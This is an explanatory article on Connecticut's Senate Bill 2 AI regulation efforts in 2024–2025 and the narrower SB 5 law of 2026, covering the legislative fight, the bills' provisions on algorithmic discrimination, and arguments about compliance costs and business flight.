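# Connecticut's SB 2: Senator Maroney, Governor Lamont and the fight over state AI regulation, 2024–2025

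## How the bill passed the Senate twice and died twice

Senate Bill 2, "An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence", would have regulated how private companies in Connecticut build and use AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The state Senate passed it in 2024 and passed a much weaker version in 2025. Both times Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, and the House of Representatives ended its session without voting on the bill. A narrower law, SB 5, passed in 2026 by 32-4 in the Senate and 131-17 in the House, according to CT Mirror, a Connecticut news site. It began to take effect that October, as Lockhart reported in *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (2026).

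Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout, so the fight was mostly within one party. The bill's author was James Maroney, a senator from Milford who co-chairs the legislature's joint General Law Committee and had already steered a data privacy act into law. Martin Looney, the Senate's president pro tempore, and Bob Duff, its majority leader, backed him and gave the bill its low number to mark it as a caucus priority. Lamont, whom Newsday (2024) described as a former cable TV entrepreneur, opposed it, as did Daniel O'Keefe, his commissioner of economic and community development. Both feared that the rules would scare off AI companies, and Lamont also disliked one small state going first. House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat from Hartford, decided whether the House would vote on the bill.

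### The 2023 law and the working group

Maroney's first AI bill dealt with the state government's own use of AI. The Senate passed it unanimously on May 11, 2023, as the Connecticut Senate Democrats announced that day in *State Senator James Maroney Leads Passage of Bill That Regulates Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The House also passed it unanimously, on May 30, and Lamont signed it in June.

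The result was Public Act 23-16, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023). It requires the Department of Administrative Services to publish a yearly inventory of every AI system that state agencies use. Each entry gives the vendor, what the system does, whether it made or materially supported a decision, and whether anyone assessed its impact beforehand. Since February 1, 2024, agencies must carry out an impact assessment before using a new AI system, to check that it will not discriminate unlawfully. If the agency head concludes that it will, the agency may not use it. The courts must follow parallel rules.

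None of this applied to private businesses. The act set up an AI Working Group of ten voting members and eleven nonvoting officials to recommend, among other things, how Connecticut should regulate private companies' use of AI. The voting seats went to people from industry, industry associations and universities, along with other experts, two of them chosen by Lamont. Maroney helped chair the group but had no vote.

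The group held seven meetings, heard more than 20 speakers and produced a 255-page report, which CT Mirror (2024) summarized that February. The report recommended more AI in government, more training for workers, and some regulation. In fairly general terms, it advised staying close to the European Union's AI Act, acting against election deepfakes and fake intimate images, and exempting scientific research. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA), a business lobby, later wrote in *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) that the group had agreed on deepfakes and training but had reached no consensus on rules for private developers and users of AI. CBIA had its own reasons to say this, since those rules were the part of SB 2 it objected to. Still, CT Mirror's summary contains no specific duties for employers, lenders or landlords. If CBIA is right, Maroney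 took the uncontroversial parts of SB 2 from the working group and had to find support for the rest himself.

### The 2024 session

Maroney and 21 other senators proposed SB 2 on February 7, 2024, the first day of a three-month session. The General Law Committee held its public hearing on February 29. CBIA supported the job-training programs and asked the committee to rework the first seven sections, which placed duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions. O'Keefe's department raised similar objections. On March 12 the committee approved a revised text 22–0, according to LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

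The Senate amended the bill on April 17 and sent it to the Judiciary Committee, which approved it 29-6 on April 22. By then Ritter had warned Maroney that he probably would not call a House vote unless Maroney addressed the administration's complaints about the first seven sections. Maroney narrowed the bill and offered a compromise. Lamont's office replied that the governor was still concerned about a "fast moving space" and did not want to stifle innovation.

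On April 24, after more than four hours of debate, the Senate nonetheless adopted a second amendment and passed the bill 24-12, with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against. CT Mirror called the vote a surprise and an unusually public break with the governor. Republicans mostly argued that the bill was well meant but premature. Tony Hwang of Fairfield said he "dearly" wanted to support it but could not tell how it would affect people. Looney conceded that the legislature would have to keep refining it.

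The bill reached the House calendar on April 25, with 13 days left in the session. A Connecticut bill must pass both chambers before it goes to the governor, but the House debates a bill on its calendar only if the speaker calls it, and he doesn't have to. Any bill still on the calendar when the session ends dies, without any House member having to vote against it or the governor having to veto it. The sponsor must then start again the next year with a new bill and a new hearing.

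According to CT Mirror, Ritter could use this power to spare Lamont from even threatening a veto openly, which the governor generally hated to do. But Ritter described the House as "stuck between" Maroney and Lamont, and after the Senate vote he suggested that he might call the bill unless the administration explicitly threatened a veto, which it had so far only hinted at. "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill,'" he said. This put the responsibility for killing the bill on Lamont.

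In early May, Lamont told the news outlet CT Insider that he would veto the bill if it reached him. Lazzaro (2024), in *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*, reported that Lamont thought the bill was too much too soon and complained about pushing through such a complicated measure in days after two weeks of heavy rewriting. He preferred a smaller bill against election deepfakes and AI-made pornography. On Tuesday, May 7, with the session due to end at midnight on May 8, Maroney said that SB 2 would not advance. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) attributed this to a standoff between Ritter and Lamont.

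House leaders said that debating a bill Lamont was certain to veto would waste time, as Keating recalled in *Proposed CT artificial intelligence law moves forward* (2025). Time was short that week, and many other major bills also failed. But SB 2 had been on the House calendar for nearly two weeks, and Ritter's own remarks suggest that Lamont's position mattered more than the lack of time.

Lamont did not veto SB 2 in either year, though some trade reports have since stated that he did. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont (2024) counted two vetoes from the 2024 session as of June 11, and SB 2 could not have been one of them because it never passed the House. In a December 2024 guide to AI law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the legislature's research office wrote that SB 2 "died on the House calendar."

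### The 2025 session and the governor's own bill

Maroney had promised to return with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition", according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*. He had some reason for hope. Colorado had passed a similar law in May 2024, so Connecticut would no longer be first. Maroney told Connecticut Public (2025) that being first had been one of Lamont's worries the year before. The 2025 session was also longer, running from January to June 4.

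This time Lamont had his own bill, SB 1249, *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Connecticut General Assembly's official history of the bill lists its introducer as "Request of the Governor". The bill would have had the state publish data useful for building AI systems, set up a fund to invest in Connecticut AI and quantum computing companies, and plan a "regulatory sandbox", a program in which companies test products for a limited time under fewer legal requirements. It would also have made clear that using AI is no defense against a legal claim. It did not include a general duty for companies to look for discrimination in their systems.

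State agencies disagreed over the two bills at the February 26 hearing on SB 2. According to the committee's summary of the testimony, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), O'Keefe liked the economic development half of SB 2 but thought its antidiscrimination rules unnecessary and preferred Lamont's approach. The state's chief data officer and the commissioner of administrative services also favored parts of SB 1249. The Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities strongly supported SB 2, arguing that AI systems trained on data from the real world pick up its history of discrimination.

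Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news outlet, reported that the governor's bill, SB 1249, would be easier than Maroney's on companies backed by Oak HC/FT, an investment firm that Lamont's wife, Annie Lamont, co-founded. It also noted that O'Keefe wanted the sandbox to focus on insurance, finance and health services, where Oak invests. Lamont's spokesperson Julia Bergman denied any conflict of interest and said that the governor had been open about his recusals on matters involving Oak. The outlet's evidence is thin, because SB 1249 was easier on nearly every AI company, whoever had funded it. The working group that Maroney helped to chair had also suggested growing the state's AI business first in health care, defense and finance.

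The General Law Committee approved both bills on March 21. Maroney was among the 20 members who voted for the governor's bill, SB 1249, according to the vote list in FastDemocracy's *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). SB 1249 went onto the Senate calendar on April 9, but it died because the Senate never voted on it, just as Maroney's bill died without a vote in the House.

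SB 2 passed the Judiciary Committee 28-11 on May 6, largely along party lines, and the Appropriations Committee on May 12. Maroney could probably have repeated the 2024 vote on the Senate floor, but this time he wanted Republican support because he thought a bipartisan vote would carry more weight in the House.

Maroney spent May 14 making concessions to win support. In the morning he announced a version that replaced the mandatory steps against discrimination with incentives to take them, but it didn't win over enough people. By about 9:30 p.m. he had agreed with Senate Republicans to drop those sections, leaving a bill mainly about telling people when AI is being used to make an important decision about them, along with the deepfake and training provisions. Debate began around 10:30, and the Senate passed the bill 32-4 shortly before midnight. CT Mirror (2025) reported that all 25 Democrats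 and seven of the 11 Republicans voted for it. Hwang, Eric Berthel, Ryan Fazio and Rob Sampson voted against it.

Some of the bill's supporters were unhappy with the version they had just passed. Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat and a member of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted yes but called the missing protections "a glaring hole". Maroney apologized to him on the floor. "I'm disappointed I didn't do the work necessary to build a bigger coalition," he told Pluribus News the next day for its article *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. He said he would try again the following year for the parts he had given up.

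For about a day, the trade looked as if it might work. Lamont had told reporters before the vote that he was "really cautious" about the bill. On Thursday he thanked Maroney for trying to broaden its support and said, "Let me read it." Ritter first said the House would "love to run the bill" if Maroney and the administration had reached a deal, according to Craven's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* (2025). But Maroney had made his deal with Senate Republicans. He told reporters that he had talked to Lamont's office about disclosure rules and found it fairly agreeable, though that was before anyone had drafted the text.

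Ritter, the speaker, had also begun leaning toward the governor's side. A year earlier he had presented himself as caught in the middle. Now, asked whether Connecticut should be the first state to regulate in this way, he said of Lamont's view, "I tend to agree with that position," and added that the state was too small (Government Technology, *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill*). Maroney therefore had less reason to expect Ritter to press Lamont again to state his position.

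The size of the Senate vote did not help much either, because overriding a veto also takes two-thirds of the House, and the House would first have to pass the bill. The House Republican leader, Vincent Candelora, noted that the Senate vote was potentially veto-proof. The 32 votes out of 36 were well above the two-thirds needed in that chamber, while the 24 votes in 2024 had been exactly two-thirds.

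The House put SB 2 on its calendar on May 16, the last entry in the Connecticut General Assembly's official history of the bill, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Lamont renewed his veto threat, Ritter declined to call the bill for a vote, and it died when the session ended on June 4. Maroney's office blamed the veto threat. CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025) attributed the bill's failure to opposition from business and the administration, and said even the reduced bill could have burdened employers by requiring human review of decisions that went against people.

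### What passed in 2025 by other routes

Several pieces of Maroney's program became law that year without SB 2. The state budget made it a crime, from October 1, 2025, to spread synthetic intimate images of someone without their consent. It also provided $500,000 for an online AI academy and $100,000 for AI training at Boys and Girls Clubs. Lamont had supported more job training and action against deepfake pornography all along, so including them in the budget removed two of the easier reasons to pass SB 2.

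A separate privacy law, SB 1295, addressed more of the disputed issues. According to CT Mirror, it requires companies that collect sensitive data to tell consumers if they use personal data to train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Consumers can refuse to let automated systems use their data for significant decisions about housing, insurance, health care, education, criminal justice or employment. They can also question an automated decision, and in housing cases they can correct wrong information and have the decision reconsidered. These rights overlap with what remained of SB 2 after May 14, but consumers have to raise objections themselves. SB 1484, a bill aimed more directly at discrimination by AI in the workplace, passed the Judiciary Committee but went no further.

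## What the bill would have required, and how it shrank

Suppose a landlord rejects an applicant because screening software confused her with someone of the same name who has an eviction on file. Under both the 2024 and 2025 versions that the Senate passed, she could have found the error and corrected it. SB 5, the law that passed in 2026, gives her no such right because its rules on automated decisions cover only jobs.

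### The main terms

SB 2 applied to *consequential decisions*. In the 2024 Senate text, as summarized in *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024) for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, these were decisions that significantly affected whether a Connecticut resident gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, education, legal services or essential government services, or the cost or terms. They also included some criminal justice decisions, such as parole. Refusing to rent someone an apartment would clearly count. Asking for a slightly larger deposit is a borderline case because it changes the terms of housing, but perhaps not significantly.

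The list got shorter in 2025. The April text left out criminal justice. The text the Senate passed in May also left out insurance and health care, and covered loans only if they were for personal, family or household purposes.

The bill covered software that was a *substantial factor* in a decision, even if it did not make the decision alone, but the meaning of that phrase kept changing. The committee text of March 2024, in LegiScan's copy, used "controlling factor" instead, which would have excluded a lot of software that only advises people. The Senate changed this to a factor that helps to make the decision and is capable of changing the outcome. The April 2025 text covered only factors that do change the outcome. It also excluded output that a person had helped to produce, if that person had seriously considered the data and could change the result. In May 2025 Maroney went back to "capable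 of altering" and dropped that exclusion. On this point the bill covered more software in May than in April, although it required much less of the companies using it.

A score that automatically rejects everyone below a cutoff is clearly a substantial factor, but one that the landlord reads alongside references and pay stubs is borderline. The 2024 Senate text and the May 2025 text probably covered the borderline score because it could have changed the outcome. Under the April 2025 text, someone would have had to show that it did change the outcome.

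A *high-risk AI system* was any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Tenant-screening software would clearly have qualified. The 2025 texts exempted everyday tools such as spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets, unless someone used them for consequential decisions. A general chatbot would therefore have been a borderline case, not high-risk when it answered tenants' questions about parking, but possibly high-risk if the landlord asked it to rank applicants. The April 2025 text was more open to dispute because it covered only systems "intended" for such decisions.

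The company that builds the screening software is a *developer*, and the landlord who uses it is a *deployer*. A landlord who retrains the software on past tenants' records is a borderline case, because anyone who "intentionally and substantially" modifies a system also counts as a developer. In the April 2025 text, such a modification meant a deliberate change that the original developer had not planned and that materially increased the risk of discrimination.

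The 2025 text defined *algorithmic discrimination* as any use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a group protected by state or federal law. Marking applicants down for their ethnicity is a clear case. A borderline case is a landlord's software that rejects people with short credit histories and so disproportionately turns away recent immigrants. The landlord may not have intended this, and whether it is unlawful depends on existing housing law. The March 2024 committee text was broader, covering any condition in which an AI system materially increases the risk of "unjustified" treatment or impact. The change to "unlawful" excluded conduct that civil rights law already allowed, but the bill still added a duty to look for discrimination in advance.

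The mistaken eviction record is not in itself algorithmic discrimination, but it could be if, for example, the software matched people by surname and made more mistakes with an ethnic group that has fewer distinct surnames. For most victims of a mix-up, the useful parts of SB 2 were the rights to an explanation, a correction and an appeal.

### The 2024 Senate text

This version would have taken effect on February 1, 2026, according to both Rice and FPF's *Setting the Stage*. Other accounts give July 1, 2025, probably because that was the date in the committee text before the Senate amended it.

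The bill would have given developers and deployers a duty of reasonable care: they had to guard consumers against any risk of algorithmic discrimination that they knew about or should have foreseen. Developers would have had to tell deployers what a system was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed, what biases it might have and what they had done about those biases. Deployers would have had to run a risk management program and write an impact assessment every year. Both would have had to publish a statement about their high-risk systems.

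The bill would have required the landlord to tell applicants beforehand that software would play a part in the decision and, after a rejection, to give the main reason, the data behind it and the source of the data. The applicant could then have corrected the data and appealed, with a human reviewing the appeal if that was technically feasible. In the example, she would have learned about the eviction and could have shown that it belonged to someone else and asked a person to reconsider her application.

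She could not have sued the landlord under SB 2 for ignoring these rules, because only the attorney general could have enforced the bill. Until June 30, 2026, companies would also have had 60 days to fix a violation. If a company had followed the bill's requirements, a court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A company could also have defended itself by showing that it had found the violation through its own testing, fixed it and followed a recognized risk framework. None of these protections would have stopped the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities from enforcing existing civil rights law.

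The requirements for small landlords are less clear. The text had an exception for deployers that had fewer than 50 full-time employees and did not train the system on their own data. CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) described this as an exemption from all reporting and notice rules and from enforcement. Rice wrote that the exception covered only the risk program and the impact assessment. Rice is probably right, since a similar exception in the 2025 bill left the duty of care and the consumer notices in place. If CBIA were right, our applicant would have had no rights against most small landlords.

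CBIA also argued that the exception would rarely help. It gave the example of an employer who buys hiring software and adjusts it with the company's own data. That employer would presumably lose the exception, though the bill did not define "training". The employer would then owe every rejected applicant an explanation and a chance to appeal. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, and defining "training" could have resolved much of it.

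### The April 2025 committee text

The General Law Committee's 2025 bill, which became File 603 in April, kept the same core and moved the start to October 1, 2026. It also kept the presumption of reasonable care for those who complied. The official text, published by the Connecticut General Assembly, shows in detail what an impact assessment had to contain:

- the system's purpose, intended uses and benefits
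- any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it
- the kinds of data going in, the outputs coming out, and any data the deployer used to customize the system
- the measures of its performance and its known limitations
- what the deployer tells consumers, and how it monitors the system after launch

The bill would have required deployers to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and to keep the records for at least three years after they last used the system. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and a similar assessment done for another law would also count. The attorney general could demand to see an assessment during an investigation, but deployers would not normally have had to publish it.

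A landlord could avoid writing one by signing a contract in which the developer took over the work. The landlord then had to use the software as the developer intended and give consumers any assessment the developer had supplied. The software also had to keep learning from more than the landlord's own data. Unlike the 2024 exception, this one had no limit on the number of employees, so a large property company could have used it.

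The bill added a third kind of business, the *integrator*, which builds someone else's high-risk system into its own product without substantially changing it. For example, a property management platform that includes another company's screening tool would be an integrator. Integrators would have owed the same duty of reasonable care and needed a contract with the developer settling who would supply the documentation. This would have closed a gap, because a landlord might deal only with the platform.

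Deployers that found their system had discriminated against at least 1,000 consumers would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Developers would have had to report similar findings to both the attorney general and the businesses using the system. The March 2024 committee text had required deployers to report discrimination against any consumer. A landlord with 40 apartments would probably never reach 1,000 consumers, though a developer that sells to hundreds of landlords might.

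In 2024 the right to appeal had covered adverse decisions in general, but now it covered only those based on inaccurate personal data. Our applicant could still have appealed, since the eviction was not hers, but someone rejected on accurate data could not, even if the software weighed that data unfairly.

### The two drafts of May 2025

Maroney's draft amendment, LCO 8188, replaced the duty of care with an incentive. If a company had taken certain steps, courts could not award punitive damages against it in lawsuits under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law over alleged discrimination by a high-risk system. Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

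According to the draft published by the Connecticut General Assembly, a deployer could qualify either by fully complying with a recognized risk standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or by doing roughly what File 603 would have required, including the risk program and yearly impact assessments. Developers had a similar choice, but also had to give deployers the information for their assessments and publish a summary of their systems. Victims could still win ordinary damages.

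This was probably a weak incentive. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for reckless or deliberate wrongdoing, and the draft's protection did not cover companies whose conduct was wanton, willful or grossly negligent. A company that had discriminated by accident already had little to fear from punitive damages. The incentive would also have done nothing for our applicant, whose problem was a wrong record. The draft still required the landlord to tell her about the software.

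LCO 8540, which the Senate adopted that night, dropped the incentive too, leaving no duty of care, risk programs or impact assessments. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), the remaining requirements for high-risk systems were disclosures to consumers, a chance to correct information, and appeals. These would have started on October 1, 2026, and only the attorney general could have enforced them.

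The bill would still have helped the rejected tenant. It would have required the landlord to tell her about the software before deciding and, after rejecting her, to explain how far the software had contributed to the decision, what type of data it had used and where the data came from. The explanation would have had to be in plain language, and in every language in which the landlord normally gives information to consumers. She could have corrected the record and appealed, and a person would have reviewed the appeal if technically feasible.

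The bill would have done much less for someone who faced discrimination based on accurate data. That person would have received a notice and a reason, but no appeal. They might never have suspected discrimination, because a reason such as "short credit history" does not show how the software treats other people. A company can detect such a pattern by testing its system across many applicants, but an individual rarely can. This strengthens Senator Gary Winfield's objection to removing the protections.

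The health care exemption was also wider than it sounds. In the text published by the Connecticut General Assembly, it excluded any "covered entity" under federal health privacy rules, a group that includes most hospitals and health insurers, as well as many of their contractors. The exemption went beyond medical decisions, so a hospital that used AI to screen job applicants would apparently have owed those applicants nothing under these provisions. The text also exempted anyone carrying out a federal contract, which, read literally, would include Connecticut's large defense manufacturers.

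### SB 5, the 2026 law

Maroney's next bill was *An Act Concerning Online Safety*. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* (2026) reported that the Senate passed it on April 21, 2026, after Maroney replaced the whole text with an amendment. The House passed it on May 1.

Lamont signed the bill on May 27. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety (Public Act 26-15)* (2026) gives May 11, but the official history in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) shows that the bill received its public act number that day. It did not reach the governor until May 14.

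The act has many separate parts, including an online AI academy and limits on social media for minors. Its main rules for private companies that build or use AI start at different times:

| Subject | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Employers that file a federal mass-layoff notice must tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI or another technological change | October 1, 2026 |
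| Whistleblowers | Developers of the largest AI models may not punish safety staff for reporting catastrophic risks | October 1, 2026 |
| Companion chatbots | Operators must watch for signs of suicide risk and refer users to help | January 1, 2027 |
| Hiring and other job decisions | Employers must tell people before using AI to make or substantially influence a decision about them | October 1, 2027 |

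The whistleblower rule covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also set up an anonymous reporting process by January 1, 2027. The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation, which is tiny for companies of that size, but the attorney general can also ask a court to order them to comply.

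A companion chatbot responds like a person and can keep up a relationship with the user. Operators must take reasonable steps to stop these chatbots from claiming to be human. If a reasonable user might mistake one for a person, the operator must either display a constant notice or repeat a reminder every three hours (every hour for minors). For minors, operators must also have measures to prevent romantic or sexual conversations and manipulation, such as the chatbot pretending to be lonely when the user wants to leave.

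SB 5 has no general duty of reasonable care, and it drops housing, credit and education from the rules on automated decisions. It also drops the rights to an explanation, a correction and an appeal that remained in SB 2 until May 2025. Legal summaries differ on whether the act requires risk assessments, but it does not require private employers to assess their hiring tools. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) lists required AI impact assessments in its section-by-section summary only for systems that state agencies acquire.

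These cuts probably explain why Lamont was willing to sign SB 5. The bill also includes three ideas from SB 1249, his own 2025 bill: a plan for a regulatory sandbox, the publication of state data useful for AI, and a rule that using AI is no defense, which SB 5 limits to job discrimination. But SB 2 already included a sandbox plan when he threatened to veto it in 2025, so the narrower rules for business probably mattered more.

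The rejected tenant therefore gets no help from SB 5. She would have to rely on the correction rights in SB 1295, the 2025 privacy law.

Suppose an employer, not a landlord, had used the software and rejected her for a job because of someone else's record. From October 2027, SB 5 requires the employer to give her written notice before deciding. According to the text published by the Connecticut General Assembly, the notice must name the software, explain its purpose, and list the kinds of personal data it will use and their sources. She might then be able to trace the error. But the act does not require the employer to tell her why it rejected her, correct the record or reconsider.

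She would be in a stronger position if the software had discriminated against her. Since October 2026, an employer facing a job discrimination complaint cannot use the software as a defense. The court or the human rights commission may also consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test their software, as LCO 8188 would have, but does not require them to.

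## The argument that the bill would drive business away

Lamont argued that if regulation became too burdensome, Connecticut would lose its AI startups to states with fewer rules. "They'll be in Georgia or Texas," he told CT Insider in 2024, as Lazzaro reported.

O'Keefe made a longer case at the hearing on February 26, 2025, testifying by video from a trade mission to India. According to CT Mirror, he warned of a "chilling effect" and said the bill would send innovators a message: "Because we don't understand this yet, you can't innovate here." Krechevsky (2025), in *Business, industry groups raise concerns about CT's efforts to regulate artificial intelligence*, quoted O'Keefe's written testimony that Connecticut would become the only state in the region that resists innovation. He also feared that some companies would leave instead of complying. Representative Roland Lemar, Maroney's co-chair,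 replied that some academic research favors setting rules at the start of an industrial revolution, before an industry becomes entrenched, and O'Keefe did not answer him.

This would be a good reason to reject the bill only if complying were expensive enough to make companies leave Connecticut or stay away, and if that loss outweighed any benefits to people beyond those existing law provided.

### What compliance would have cost

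CBIA's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* (2025) illustrated the burden with the example of a small employer hiring someone. CBIA claimed the employer would need separate impact assessments for each job board's algorithm, the tool that set the salary range, the software that screened applicants and even the program that scheduled interviews.

Some of this is exaggerated. Screening software would clearly have needed an assessment, but a program that schedules interviews rarely affects who gets the job, so it probably would not have counted as high-risk. Job boards are a harder case, because an algorithm that shows an ad mostly to men could affect who gets hired. Both the 2024 bill and the April 2025 text let one assessment cover several comparable systems. Still, a small company would have had to spend time working out which of its tools the bill covered, even if it covered none of them.

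The Connecticut Hospital Association (2025) called the bill "unworkable" for health care and said it would interfere with software that spots possible cancers on scans, checks for dangerous drug interactions or fills empty appointments. But the February draft already had some exemptions for health care. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary of the testimony, AdvaMed, a trade group for medical device makers, noted an exemption for devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, which would cover much medical imaging software. LeadingAge Connecticut, which represents aging-services providers, thanked the committee for exempting organizations covered by federal health privacy rules. The hospitals found the wording of the exemptions confusing and wanted a complete exemption. They got most of what they wanted in the version the Senate passed in May, so their objection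 can't explain why that version also failed.

The American Staffing Association said staffing agencies search so many résumés that they could not notify everyone whose résumé the software had screened, or explain every rejection. It added that agencies know little about how their software works and cannot change its design. The bill partly addressed this by requiring developers to provide documentation. But an agency that searches 10,000 résumés to fill one job might still have owed thousands of people a notice, and possibly an explanation.

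None of the bill's critics cited here (CBIA, the hospitals and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank) put a dollar figure on these costs. In *Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, Thierer (2025) argued that only the largest companies could afford to comply, and quoted an analyst at a venture capital firm who said some startups have no full-time lawyer. This is plausible, but it does not show how much legal work the bill would have created.

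Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, which CIO Dive described as an industry coalition backed by dozens of tech companies, estimated that compliance would cost about $224 million in Connecticut. The committee's summary notes that she explained her calculation but does not include it or specify whether the cost was yearly. One of the group's staff wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that it had also estimated $290 million for a similar bill in Virginia. (The National Law Review gave nearly $30 million for the Virginia bill, probably by mistake.) Virginia has more than twice as many people as Connecticut, so the Connecticut figure is much higher per resident. Connecticut's February draft may have been more expensive to comply with because it also regulated general-purpose AI models. The $224 million estimate cannot apply to the May version, which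 did not require impact assessments or risk programs.

The bill made some allowances for small companies. The 2024 text excused many companies with fewer than 50 employees from the most demanding paperwork. The 2025 committee text gave companies a one-year grace period to fix violations, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) analysis of the bill. It also required the attorney general to set up a program to help small businesses comply, but the program depended on available money, and CBIA was right that the bill did not guarantee any. Companies that already followed a recognized risk framework could have reused much of that work. Workday, which sells software for managing employees, liked this approach, though it wanted other changes.

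Small businesses disagreed about the bill. Olander (2025), testifying for a chamber of commerce with more than 550 members around Hartford, asked for an exemption for small businesses. Rock Vitale, the founder of soEasie.com, supported the bill and its impact assessments but wanted an exemption too. Matthew Wallace, who runs a small Connecticut company called VRSim, thought the extra cost would be low because the bill required testing only for bias. He also hoped the bill's proposed AI institute would bring small companies funding and infrastructure.

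### Whether companies would have left

A startup that moved to Georgia, as in Lamont's example, would have escaped few of its duties under the bill, which applied to anyone doing business in Connecticut, wherever their offices were. A startup in Atlanta that sold hiring software to a Hartford employer would have had the same duties as one in Stamford. And since the bill protected Connecticut consumers, the Stamford company would apparently have had few or no duties under it for software used only on applicants in Texas.

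Companies had other ways to avoid the bill. A developer could have stopped selling its product in Connecticut, which has only about 1% of the US population, and lost fairly little revenue. An employer could have moved jobs to another state. Or a business could have stopped using AI for important decisions, as CBIA's Chris Davis predicted many small businesses would in *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Letter to Speaker Ritter on SB 2* argued in 2024 that legal and compliance worries were already keeping small companies from adopting AI. But SB 2 was not law then, so at least some of those worries must have come from other rules or uncertainty about them, and clearer rules could have either eased the worries or made them worse.

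Another version of O'Keefe's argument does not depend on what the bill required. Founders and investors might avoid a state because of its reputation for regulating technology, even if its rules were cheap to follow. Rocky Mountain Voice reported public remarks in Colorado by the investor Dan Caruso, who said that when tech leaders see posts about the state, "they just cross Colorado off the list."

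Colorado offers limited evidence on whether SB 2 would drive business away. It passed a law much like SB 2 in 2024, but *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (Xikis, 2026) explains that the state replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. No one could therefore measure the cost of complying with the original law. At most, researchers could look for companies that left in anticipation of it.

The most widely repeated numbers come from a model by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank that promotes free enterprise. The report's introduction and key findings do not name a funder. The institute estimated that the Colorado law would result in roughly 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030 among businesses that use AI. It assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including finance, housing and health care. It called this a minimal burden but did not derive the 1% from the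 law's requirements. For comparison, it cited a figure for the average company's total spending on human resources, about 1.5% of operating expenses.

Its other main estimate, 30,359 lost jobs across the technology sector, is weaker still. The institute started with a 2018 study of venture capital after the European Union adopted the GDPR, its general data protection law. It then went through three steps:

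- It assumed that Colorado would lose 17% of its expected growth in venture investment, the lowest drop in the European study. This cost 328 jobs.
- It raised the drop to about 40%, the fall in the amount raised in an average European deal, and called this scenario more likely. This cost 764 jobs.
- It applied the 40% to the whole technology sector's contribution to economic growth. This cost 30,359 jobs.

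Nearly all of the job losses come from the last step, and the institute gave no evidence that an entire sector's growth would fall by the same proportion as the size of a venture deal. The GDPR is also much broader, applying to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data.

Others have repeated these results as if they were additional evidence. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) posted an opinion piece warning that 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion were at risk, figures that match the institute's. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, used the institute's method to predict that 92,000 jobs would be lost if the whole country adopted Colorado's rules. These numbers depend on the first study's assumptions, so any doubts about those assumptions apply to them too.

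The opinion piece also claimed that the AI law had helped start a "tech-exodus", citing a report by the Colorado Chamber Foundation, the chamber's research arm. Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* (2026) said the foundation counted at least 98 companies that had left Colorado, cut back there or chosen another state since 2019. The count starts five years before Colorado passed its AI law. Summit Daily's *Nearly 100 Colorado businesses have left or scaled back operations since 2019* reported that the foundation blamed overregulation in general and the cost of living. Rocky Mountain Voice described a survey of employers in which 41% named labor and employment rules as their top concern and 32% named environmental rules.

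Colorado had a net loss of six company headquarters in 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Report says 98 businesses have left Colorado* (2026), and the data analytics company Palantir moved to Florida the next year. More than 300 business leaders have complained that regulation is pushing companies out. Governor Jared Polis, who had his own doubts about the AI law, told the Wall Street Journal that "far more" companies were arriving than leaving, according to PYMNTS. The AI law may have added to a reputation that Colorado already had, but there is no good evidence that it caused many companies to move. In Connecticut, several witnesses predicted departures, but the committee's summary of their testimony names no company that planned to leave.

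### Whether existing law was enough

Discrimination in hiring, lending and housing was already illegal in Connecticut, whether or not a company used software. After the 2025 bill failed, CBIA said the state's "existing robust nondiscrimination laws" protected consumers without costly new rules. Thierer and O'Keefe made the same point at the hearing, and both preferred to build on existing law where it fell short.

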